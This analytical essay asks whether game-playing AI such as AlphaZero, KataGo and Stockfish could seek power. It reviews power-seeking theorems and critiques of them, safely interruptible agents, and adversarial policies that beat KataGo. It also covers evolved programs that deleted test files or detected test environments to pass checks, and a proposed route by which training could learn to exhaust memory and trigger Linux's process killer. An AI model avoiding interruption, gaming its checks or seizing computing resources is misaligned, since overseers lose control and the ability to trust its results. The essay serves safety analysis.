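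Chess fits the theorem's setting if we hold the opponent's strategy fixed and treat it as part of the environment. The states are then board positions, and the permanent outcomes are final positions. Ending the game at once leads to one final position, while playing on usually leaves many possible. Ending the game at once is therefore not optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to final positions.

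This is power-seeking inside the game. No position represents the computer being off, so the theorem does not imply that a chess program would try to prevent shutdown. It could imply that only if someone added the off switch to the set of states and gave the program actions that affect it. Training the program for longer on the same positions would not make either change.

Chess also shows that a result about "most reward functions" may not hold for a particular one. The rules reward checkmate, so a program that can checkmate on its next move should do so, even though this ends the game and removes every other option.

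### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorem falls well short of showing that AI would seek power in a catastrophic way. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help with many different goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. Arguments for an AI catastrophe need the third and strongest claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

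Omohundro's robot has no such values, because he gave it a utility function that contains only chess. The bank example therefore does not show that this robot would behave well, but it does give some reason to doubt that anyone would build such an agent.

Thorstad raises three difficulties for the theorem itself. The first is that avoiding shutdown is different from trying to disempower people. An agent that already wanted to take over would have a reason to stay on, but so would one that wanted to drink green tea or save the whales. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, helps with those goals too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

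His second difficulty is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. An agent can move around inside Dreamland but can never leave. In the small case above, replacing the single off state with ten Dreamland states gives thirteen permanent outcomes. If every order of thirteen different rewards counts equally, the best outcome is in Dreamland in ten cases out of thirteen, or about 77%. By the theorem's method of counting, most agents would go there voluntarily.

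If the prediction is correct, there is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because the result depends on how someone divides the world into states. The objection does not affect Omohundro's robot, because we already know that its goal is to win games of chess, and it could not do that in Dreamland.

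Thorstad's last objection is to the swapping of rewards. An agent acts on the values it has, so it is not clear why rearranged versions of them should matter. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts would describe a robber, but it does not show that he could easily have become one. To predict what an AI system will value, we need to know how its training works. AlphaZero's training rewards winning, so a rearranged reward function that favoured losing would be no more relevant to AlphaZero than the robber is to Thorstad.

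Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the possible reward functions are not equally likely, but added that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), offers a fuller reply, though it predates Thorstad's paper. It extends the results to decision-making procedures that are not optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner notes that useful training processes often have this property, since developers want to aim them at many different tasks. He also proves that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows as more power is at stake.

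This answers the complaint that real systems are not optimal. It only partly answers Thorstad, because developers do not choose settings at random. Settings that make up a large share of all the possible ones may make up a small share of the ones developers would actually use.

Turner has a better reply to Thorstad's optimism about advanced systems. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Turner argues in the thesis that a system may know exactly what people want and still not do it, because it selects plans by a different standard. A good answer in a conversation is stronger evidence of what a model knows than of what it would do if it acted on its own for weeks with a badly chosen objective.

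### Which learning algorithms come to avoid interruption

Thorstad argues that a threat matters much less if engineers can easily fix it. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had already looked for such a fix in 2016. Their paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Its owners want it to carry boxes. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, carrying boxes now earns an average of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. In other circumstances, a robot might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

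Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether this happens can depend on one term in the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards one of these targets:

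$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new state. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes. If an operator forces the agent to stop, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate and Q-learning does not.

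"Safely Interruptible Agents" uses a small example to prove that Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently to interruption. An agent can stay in one place and earn 0.9 at every step, or take a route that earns 1 at every step. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so staying is worth 1.8 in total and the route is worth 2. Suppose an operator interrupts the agent at the second point on the route at least half the time, and an interrupted step earns nothing. The route is then worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, which is less than staying. Sarsa learns this lower value and avoids the route. Q-learning still values the route at 2 and goes back to it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

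Orseau and Armstrong then address the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown, citing Omohundro. As a counter-example, they take an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally, on average over time, in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent. They prove that a modified version is safely interruptible, so great intelligence does not by itself imply resistance to an operator.

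The chess robot guarded its switch because its calculation included a 1% daily chance of shutdown. A safely interruptible robot would calculate as though that chance were zero. Over the next 100 days, its expected total would be 10,000 games if it ignored the switch and 5,000 if it spent half its time guarding it, so it would ignore the switch.

This protection covers only the kinds of interruption the designers have specified, so it may not apply if a person smashes the robot or removes its battery. The agent must sometimes ignore the button early in training, because constant interruptions could prevent it from exploring enough to learn the task. The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if it can break something permanently.

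Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible. In training, these methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly towards higher reward instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers later used methods from this family to train language models with rewards.

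## 2017 onwards: what more compute did for game-playing programs

Since 2017, companies and volunteers have put very large amounts of computing into programs that play chess and Go. The programs have become much stronger, but there is no known case of one acting to affect anything outside its game. If optimisation alone could make a game-playing program dangerous, some sign of it might have appeared by now.

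### How much computing the programs received

According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the compute used in well-known training runs grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* notes that this analysis covered only about 15 systems, but AlphaGo Zero was certainly one of the largest training runs of its time.

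Outsiders have to reconstruct such totals from the hardware. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, did this for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 boards of chips. A board can do 420 trillion operations per second, and Lyzhov assumed that a third of this capacity was in use:

$$12 \times 44 \times 86{,}400 \times 32 \times (4.2\times10^{14}) \times 0.33 \approx 2\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

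Lyzhov puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about the same level, and estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used about 1.5 times as much. By other estimates, AlphaGo Zero used slightly more compute than GPT-3, and no known training run exceeded it until August 2021. Both runs took a few times $10^{23}$ FLOP, and a difference this small means little because the share of hardware capacity in use is a guess.

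AlphaZero's chess training used less compute than AlphaGo Zero's training. Google rated its first-generation chips at 92 trillion operations per second. If all 5,000 chips had run at full speed for nine hours, generating the self-play games would have taken about $1.5\times10^{22}$ operations, less than a tenth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, whereas GPT-3, trained with a similar amount of computing, could translate, summarise and answer questions on many subjects. The comparison is not controlled, because GPT-3's network was thousands of times larger and most of AlphaGo Zero's computing went into playing games rather than adjusting weights. Still, it counts against the idea that enough optimisation produces general abilities whatever the task. Even AlphaZero, whose learning method works for several games, needed a separately trained network for each one.

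KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns from self-play much as AlphaZero does. According to its training page, 1,520 volunteers have contributed more than 106 million training games since November 2020, compared with the 44 million used to train AlphaZero at chess.

Stockfish's developers use a different kind of optimisation, selecting among whole programs. A testing system called Fishtest plays each proposed version against the old one on volunteers' computers. A commenter on the forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* explains that every change must pass this test. Such selection could in principle reward sabotage, but people write the candidates, and their aim is better chess. The candidates cover a tiny part of the space of possible programs, and nobody has a reason to include a hostile one.

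### What a doubling of compute buys

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex suits a study of scaling because the board can be any size, and the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training, and every version played 1,024 games against each of the others.

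Once a network had begun to improve on random play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. Jones describes this as winning about two-thirds of games against an opponent with half the compute (the Elo formula gives 70%). A simple model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins, also gives two-thirds. A player with twice its opponent's compute draws two of every three numbers, and each number is equally likely to be the highest. Jones thought the resemblance might be a coincidence.

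Ratings stopped rising when the networks could match MoHex. Reaching that level on the 9 by 9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. Each increase in board size, such as from 8 by 8 to 9 by 9, multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A network with a tenth of the training compute could play as well if it searched about 15 times as much per move.

Performance rose smoothly. Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, which might have meant that a network had found a key insight. The smooth rise is some evidence against the fear that scaling a game program will suddenly produce something new, although Hex has very simple rules and Jones measured only how well the networks played.

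Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern with a smaller gain. They trained agents of many sizes on Connect Four and on Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. If agents A and B have training compute $C_A$ and $C_B$, and each has the best network size for its budget, A's expected score is

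$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+(C_B/C_A)^{0.55}}$$

With twice B's compute, A would score 59%, a lead of about 66 Elo points. With ten times as much, it would score 78%. In both games the trend continued until the agents were close to perfect play.

| Source | Game | What doubles | Elo gained | Where it flattens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | Training compute | About 150 | Perfect play |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | Training compute | About 66 | Near-perfect play |
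| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | Network size, with ample training | About 105 | Near-perfect play |
| KataGo | Go | Speed of search | Perhaps 150–250 | No figure |

KataGo's estimate comes from games between its own networks, which may inflate the ratings a little.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also improved very little late in training, but they may not have been close to perfect play. If the relation found for Connect Four and Pentago also holds for Go and chess, DeepMind could have trained stronger players with the same compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. Neumann and Gros warn that it may not hold, because Go and chess are much more complex and DeepMind used a different kind of network.

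More optimisation can also make a program worse at its own game. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits. Larger networks played better up to a certain size and worse beyond it. Oware agents trained with other settings obtained higher ratings, so these networks had not reached perfect play.

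The cause seems to be which positions come up most often. In Connect Four, the number of possible positions grows as the game goes on, so any particular late position is rare. Checkers and Oware games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions appear many times in the training data. The extra capacity in the largest networks improved their predictions of how these positions would turn out, which reduced the training loss. But the networks became worse at the early positions, where good play matters more, and so won less often.

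### The draw ceiling

Chess has a finite number of positions, and its rules stop games from going on forever. With perfect play by both sides, the starting position must therefore be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Nobody has proved which, but most experts expect a draw, and the results of strong play support this. Engine tournaments often start from unbalanced openings because the best programs would otherwise draw nearly every game. In top-level correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days before moving, almost all games are draws.

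*Fairer Chess* (2021) gives a little evidence from analysis rather than results. Stockfish 13 searched one ordinary opening position to a depth of 47 and evaluated it as exactly equal. Stockfish's high-confidence evaluations are sometimes wrong, so this alone would not settle much. On Go's small 9 by 9 board, the *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) found that most lines previously evaluated as draws were still evaluated as draws after the data grew by about 70%, though some other evaluations changed a great deal.

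Draws also limit how far ahead a stronger program can get. AlphaZero won about 26 games against Stockfish for each one it lost, but most of their 1,000 games were draws, so it scored only 57.45%, a lead of about 52 Elo points. If chess is a draw with perfect play, two perfect programs would have equal scores.

In AlphaZero's training, the pressure to get better results fades at this ceiling as the results stop varying, rather than building up and pushing the program towards some other way to win. If every game is a draw, the result $z$ is 0, the network learns to predict a value $v$ of 0, and the term $(z-v)^2$ in the loss disappears. Training still pushes the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranks highest, but those are all chess moves.

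Against a perfect opponent, the only way to do better than a draw would be to act outside the game, for example by slowing down the opponent's computer or changing the recorded result. AlphaZero cannot represent or take such actions. Against an imperfect opponent, it could still gain by setting traps that exploit that opponent's weaknesses, but those traps would consist only of chess moves.

Full-size Go has more room for improvement. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 would now need a three-stone head start to play KataGo on equal terms, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). But KataGo's lead over humans is smaller than some people thought. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes a July 2026 match in which the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start,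 though some analysts had suggested he might need six. Shin had put his chances at about 10%, and said afterwards that he still could not claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

He thought KataGo's weakness was that it was "too perfect" and took no desperate risks when behind. One would expect this from self-play, because a program that learns by playing a copy of itself isn't particularly rewarded for bad moves that work only if a human misses the reply.

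How much a superhuman player can achieve also depends on the game. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AlphaZero found no shortcut to victory and rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. It estimates that losing the queen would cut AlphaZero's rating from about 3,500 to 1,500, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily. The estimate is plausible, but nobody has tested it by playing this match.

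One objection, made in reply to the post, is that the advantage of superhuman skill depends on the domain, and chess is only one example. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw with a careful child. A chess engine can give a grandmaster a head start of two pawns and still win, as Komodo did against Hikaru Nakamura in 2020. Richer domains might give a superhuman system a larger advantage. This is a reasonable worry about systems that act in the wider world rather than on a board.

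### How a weak player beats KataGo

Elo ratings describe average results against a range of opponents, so they can hide serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training programs solely to beat KataGo.

Wang and colleagues started each attacking program, or adversary, with random weights and had it play fixed copies of KataGo. They began with old, weak versions so that the adversary had a chance of winning early on, and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved. During a search, AlphaZero predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. The adversary used KataGo's network instead, so it could look for moves that KataGo in particular would answer badly. It could query that network but had no access to its weights.

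The first adversary had 0.13% as much training as KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing when the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules, then passed as well, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by preventing KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary.

The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded it. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. It was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it lost to human amateurs. Human experts learned the method from its games and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman Go programs.

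KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which detects local patterns.

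Each defence helped against attacks it had been trained on, but new attackers still beat it. The search column gives the number of positions the defending program examined per move. KataGo is superhuman at 64 positions per move, while the transformer program needed 32,768 to match top humans. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defence | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
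|---|---|---|
| Added examples, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Added examples, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added examples, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added examples, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve several attackers. The one that won 91% of its games used a new trick in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. The one that won 81% needed less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but its win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. More search therefore makes some attacks less successful but doesn't stop them completely.

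In August 2026, KataGo switched its self-play to transformer networks, which are stronger than its old ones. But the results of Tseng and colleagues give little reason to expect that the switch alone will fix the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because an opponent that shares a program's blind spots will not expose them.

The adversaries were rewarded for winning, and exploiting a flaw in KataGo was easier than learning to play Go well. They could only place stones or pass, so they could only find flaws that those moves exploit. If they had been able to run commands on KataGo's computer, they might have learned to sabotage it instead, had that been easier still.

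### Fortresses that Stockfish misjudges

Stockfish can misjudge a fortress, a position in which the side with fewer pieces has arranged them so that the opponent cannot break through. A person may see this at once. Stockfish looks for progress by examining more and more moves, and it can keep counting the extra pieces as an advantage until its search reaches the point where the 50-move rule would end the game. That rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

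*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero, using a transformer network, drew against Stockfish by building a fortress in a lost position. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and evaluated its advantage at +7. Its evaluation stayed above +3, which corresponds to a winning chance of more than 99%, for over 100 moves.

These errors are hard to predict. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested Stockfish on variations of a blocked position associated with the mathematician Roger Penrose. Stockfish evaluated some of the draws correctly but misjudged others that look much the same to a person. One side's large material advantage may have caused these errors. Stockfish also evaluated one winning position as a draw. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found cases where Leela Chess Zero gave different evaluations to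 positions that should have the same value.

Fishtest helps explain why Stockfish still has trouble with fortresses. According to the commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, fortresses are rare, and code to detect them has not added enough strength to justify its complexity. The commenter thought it would be fairly easy to make a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall. Selecting for average results can therefore leave an obvious mistake in place for years, and more such selection will not necessarily remove it.

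But Stockfish's rating is more than 800 points above the human record, and it beats everyone despite making mistakes that a beginner could spot. The post concludes that a system competing with people for control of something important might likewise win while failing at tasks that people find easy. This is right, so fortress errors and ring attacks are not evidence that AI in general is safe. They do suggest that extreme skill at a game can develop without the broad understanding needed to plan how to affect the outside world.

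### How much the lack of incidents can tell us

If something has never happened in $n$ independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance per trial at about $3/n$. If we treat each of KataGo's 106 million training games as a trial, the chance of harmful behaviour outside the game is below about 1 in 35 million per game. This estimate assumes that somebody would have noticed such behaviour. It also applies only to further games by similar programs on similar computers, not to a program that can write files or send messages.

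The lack of incidents is also consistent both with the view that a chess program can never be dangerous, because it only outputs moves, and with the view that the danger begins at a billion times AlphaZero's compute. It counts only against the view that the amount of optimisation in AlphaGo Zero or KataGo was already enough to be dangerous. Language models have since been trained with far more compute than either program, so the record of game programs does not cover the highest levels of optimisation available to developers.

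The scaling studies also might not have detected a change in how a network chooses its moves, because they measured wins and losses. Two networks that played the same moves would have received the same rating, even if only one had learned to plan towards an aim of its own.

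## 2018: how a tree search might affect the computer it runs on

In 1997, a program far weaker than AlphaZero did affect something outside its game when it won at tic-tac-toe by making its opponents run out of memory. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the case among 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who breed computer programs. A commenter on an online forum later used it as a model for how AlphaZero might learn to shut down other programs on its computer. The proposal doesn't require AlphaZero to want to stay on or to know what a computer is, so it avoids the main objections to Omohundro's chess robot.

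### Programs that scored well in unexpected ways

The tic-tac-toe player came from a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. For the final project, students entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. Most wrote ordinary search programs. One entry was a neural network produced by digital evolution, in which a computer tests many versions of a program and copies the best ones with small random changes. The network received the board and returned the coordinates of its next move.

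Since the board had no edge, the network had to be able to output coordinates of any size. Its output units therefore used an exponential function, which turns a moderate change inside the network into an enormous change in the move. With the simplest form of that function, e^x, an input of 5 gives a coordinate of about 148, and an input of 10 gives about 22,026.

Versions that opened with an extremely distant move won many games. The opposing programs kept a copy of the board in memory and enlarged it to include each new move. If a program uses one byte per square, a board 22,026 squares on each side takes up about 485 megabytes. An ordinary computer in 1997 had far less memory than that, so the opposing programs crashed and forfeited.

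The network had no information about memory or about how its opponents worked. Versions that happened to play distant moves won more often, so the evolutionary process kept them. A chess program could not win this way, because its moves are limited to 64 squares. But the case counts against Broersen's view that a game program cannot, by definition, win by means outside the game.

Some of the other programs interfered with the test itself. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In one experiment, it scored candidates by comparing their output with the correct output, which was stored in files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the files, and without them the test gave every candidate full marks. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time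 a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

Lehman and colleagues also describe simulated soft robots that exploited a shortcut their simulator used to reduce computation. The simulator advanced time in small steps, but used larger steps for robots with fewer cells, based on an estimate that they needed less precision. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During these larger steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground, and the simulator pushed them out with a corrective force. The energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Having few cells had changed how precisely the computer simulated the robots, even though they had no access to the simulator's settings.

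Physical devices have even more properties that a designer can overlook. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, from transistors and programmable switches. Some high-scoring circuits amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating a signal, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The test measured only the output, so a relayed signal scored as well as a generated one.

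Engineers call an unintended route of this kind a side channel. A side channel can carry effects out of a program, as when the tic-tac-toe player used up its opponents' memory, or carry information in, as with the radio waves. Every running program has some side channels because it uses memory, processor time and electricity.

### Why selection can exploit facts that nobody modelled

A small calculation shows how selecting whole programs by their results can favour sabotage over good play. Suppose program A wins 55% of its games by playing well. Program B plays worse and wins only half of its normal games, but it crashes the opponent in one game out of five. B's overall win rate is

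$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 60\%$$

The selection process keeps B. Nobody had to include crashing in a model or a list of possible moves, because the test ran on a real computer where crashing was possible. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole is often simpler to evolve than the behaviour the researchers wanted, so evolution may well reach it first.

Minimax search could not find this trick, because it works out the consequences of moves from the rules of chess, which don't cover the computer's memory. A chess program can therefore exploit a side channel only if another process, such as training or selection, uses results from real runs.

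More optimisation can help such a process exploit smaller effects. In a test of $n$ games without draws between evenly matched players, the typical random error in the measured win rate is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. AlphaGo Zero used 400 games to compare two versions of its network. Over that many games the error is 2.5 percentage points, too large to detect a side effect that raises the win rate by 0.1 points. Over the 44 million games of AlphaZero's chess training, the error would be less than 0.01 points, and the same side effect would be easy to detect. This exaggerates what a real training run could detect, because a real run does not spend all its games comparing two fixed strategies. Still, it is a reason to expect more trouble from side channels as training grows.

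Selection can also defeat attempts to correct it. Charles Ofria reported an example from his work on digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves and could copy faster by performing certain tasks. To stop them from getting faster, he had his system move each mutant to a separate test environment and eliminate it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared.

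Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could then copy itself faster. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

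None of these organisms planned to deceive anyone. But as long as selection continued, it favoured whichever organisms happened to get round each incomplete fix. Carlsmith's contrast between a power-seeking system and a passive accident such as nuclear contamination is a little too sharp, because selection can work against a clean-up even if none of the programs has any aim.

These accounts show that such exploits happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose from 90 submissions, so their collection excludes uneventful experiments.

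### The proposal for AlphaZero

The proposal about AlphaZero came up in a discussion of whether an intelligent system must have goals. In December 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, criticised the idea that we can predict a powerful system's behaviour from the fact that it maximises expected utility. He pointed out that we can describe any behaviour that way. Take any policy, and define a utility function over histories $h$ and actions $a$:

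$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns the maximum of 1 at every step, so a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises some utility function. But this gives it no reason to protect itself. If it breaks down, we can choose a function that gives 1 to breaking down at that moment. A robot that tried to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to protect itself, because breaking down would reduce the number of twitches. Shah concluded that Omohundro's subgoals follow only if we already know that a system pursues goals. He agreed that people may well build such systems, but that is a claim about what people want to build.

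A commenter replied that a chess program seems as goal-directed as anything could be, yet chess and Go programs had become superhuman without anyone seeing one kill other processes (running programs) on its computer to get more resources. The commenter wrote that a theory that could not explain this "doesn't sound very useful". Someone else suggested that a tree search would never lead to killing other processes, though an evolved chess program might do so.

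Another participant called this unimaginative and described how AlphaZero might do it:

1. The search stores the positions it examines, so a bigger search needs more memory. Suppose the programmer has forgotten to set a limit, or has set it wrongly.
2. The search uses up the computer's memory. When Linux runs out, a part of the system called the out-of-memory killer ends a program to free some, and it may not end the one that caused the shortage. The participant had seen Linux kill the wrong programs in this way.
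3. The search takes over the freed memory, examines more positions and evaluates them more accurately.
4. The better evaluations lead to more wins, so training reinforces whatever came before them. The network learns to search widely early in the game, which exhausts the memory, and then to use the extra space later on.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, other programs use 12 of them, and each stored position takes 200 bytes. The search can then hold 20 million positions in the remaining 4 gigabytes. If the other programs were gone, it could hold 80 million, or two doublings. KataGo's developers estimate that each doubling of search speed in Go adds perhaps 150 to 250 Elo points, so the extra memory could make the program much stronger if it had time to fill it.

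The network could learn to search widely before move 20 and narrowly afterwards without any information about other programs, how much memory was left, or why this strategy worked. The participant thought it could recognise a late stage of the game from the complexity of the position. AlphaZero's input also includes the move count, which is an easier signal to use.

### Whether the steps would work

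The loop could hardly have started in AlphaZero as DeepMind trained it. During self-play, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation adds at most one position to the tree, so at 200 bytes per position, a search would need about 160 kilobytes. Even if the computer ran out of memory for some other reason, extra space would not make the search deeper, because it would still stop at 800 simulations.

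Matches involve much longer searches than training. At AlphaZero's match speed of 60,000 positions per second, filling 4 gigabytes of memory would take five and a half minutes, which is possible in a slow game. But the program no longer learns during matches, so training could not reinforce the effect.

The network also has less influence over memory than the proposal assumes. It affects which positions the search examines, but 800 simulations add about the same number of positions whether the search goes wide or deep. After each move, AlphaGo Zero kept the branch below the move it played and discarded the rest of the tree. If a program does this, a narrow search concentrated on one move leaves more in memory than a wide one, which is the opposite of what the proposal requires.

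It is also hard to see how AlphaZero's loss could reward the habit. If other programs stop running halfway through a self-play game, both sides search more deeply from then on, and neither becomes more likely to win. If an early search was unusually wide, the network learns to imitate it, but no term in the loss rewards that search for making another one more accurate 30 moves later.

The participant who proposed the mechanism partly anticipated this, allowing that standard AlphaZero might not detect the benefit, which might look like noise in the value estimates. The proposal would work better in related programs whose network directly controls how the tree grows, because training could then connect a pattern of growth with the results of whole games.

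Suppose somebody builds such a program and trains it against a set of other programs, with a time limit instead of a fixed number of simulations and no limit on memory. Normally it wins 50% of its games. Searching widely at the start is slightly wasteful and reduces this to 49%. But in one game out of ten, it causes the operating system to kill some unrelated program, and the bigger search then wins 85% of the time. The overall win rate is

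$$0.9 \times 49\% + 0.1 \times 85\% = 52.6\%$$

Training would reinforce the habit. But if the operating system killed the game-playing program itself in half of those cases, and each crash counted as a loss, the win rate would be 48.4% and training would weaken the habit.

Which of these happens depends on what else is running. By default, Linux usually kills the process using the most memory. If the search holds 4 gigabytes and another program holds 12, Linux will probably kill the other program. If the search is instead running alongside twelve programs that hold one gigabyte each, it is the largest process and Linux will probably kill it. A behaviour learned on one computer could therefore be useless or harmful to the program on another.

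A limit on memory would break the loop at the start, and game programs often have one. The limit has to count the right thing, though. The proposal mentions a programmer who limits the depth of the search instead of the total number of positions. This table shows how much memory a full search needs for the positions five moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately:

| Legal moves in each position | Positions five moves ahead | Memory at 200 bytes each |
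|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 20 megabytes |
| 20 | 3.2 million | 640 megabytes |
| 35 | 52.5 million | 10.5 gigabytes |

In a crowded middlegame, where a player typically has 35 legal moves, this limit would let the search fill most of a 16-gigabyte computer's memory. A programmer who tested the limit only on simple endgames might think it was safe.

The mechanism also needs a program that learns. Another commenter suggested that we might not have seen such behaviour because nobody had run the programs for long enough. But the commenter thought that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would probably not do it even if it ran for longer, because they understood that it did not learn. A fixed search program with a memory fault might kill another program by accident, but it would not get better at doing so.

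### How far the habit could go

The program could gain at most the memory of the computer it runs on in this way, which is 16 gigabytes in the example. Once the other programs are gone, searching even more widely has no further benefit, and the pressure towards the habit disappears.

To get more memory than that, the program would have to reach a second computer. A person could see that killing processes and taking over another machine both provide memory, and switch plans. The network has learned only a pattern of searching. Its world model contains chess positions, so it doesn't represent memory as something other computers also have. Training could still teach it to reach another computer by trial and error, but only if it could sometimes do so by chance and win more games as a result. A program that outputs only chess moves, and whose only side effect is using up memory, will not accidentally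 send a working copy of itself over a network.

The programs that GenProg evolved could do more, because they consisted of ordinary code. A single change could make one of them delete a file. If developers evolved chess programs in the same way and gave the candidates access to a network, random changes could at least produce attempts to use it. The range of possible side effects matters more here than how well the programs play chess. A recommender system can have much broader side effects than a chess program, since what it shows people can change the people whose clicks it learns from.

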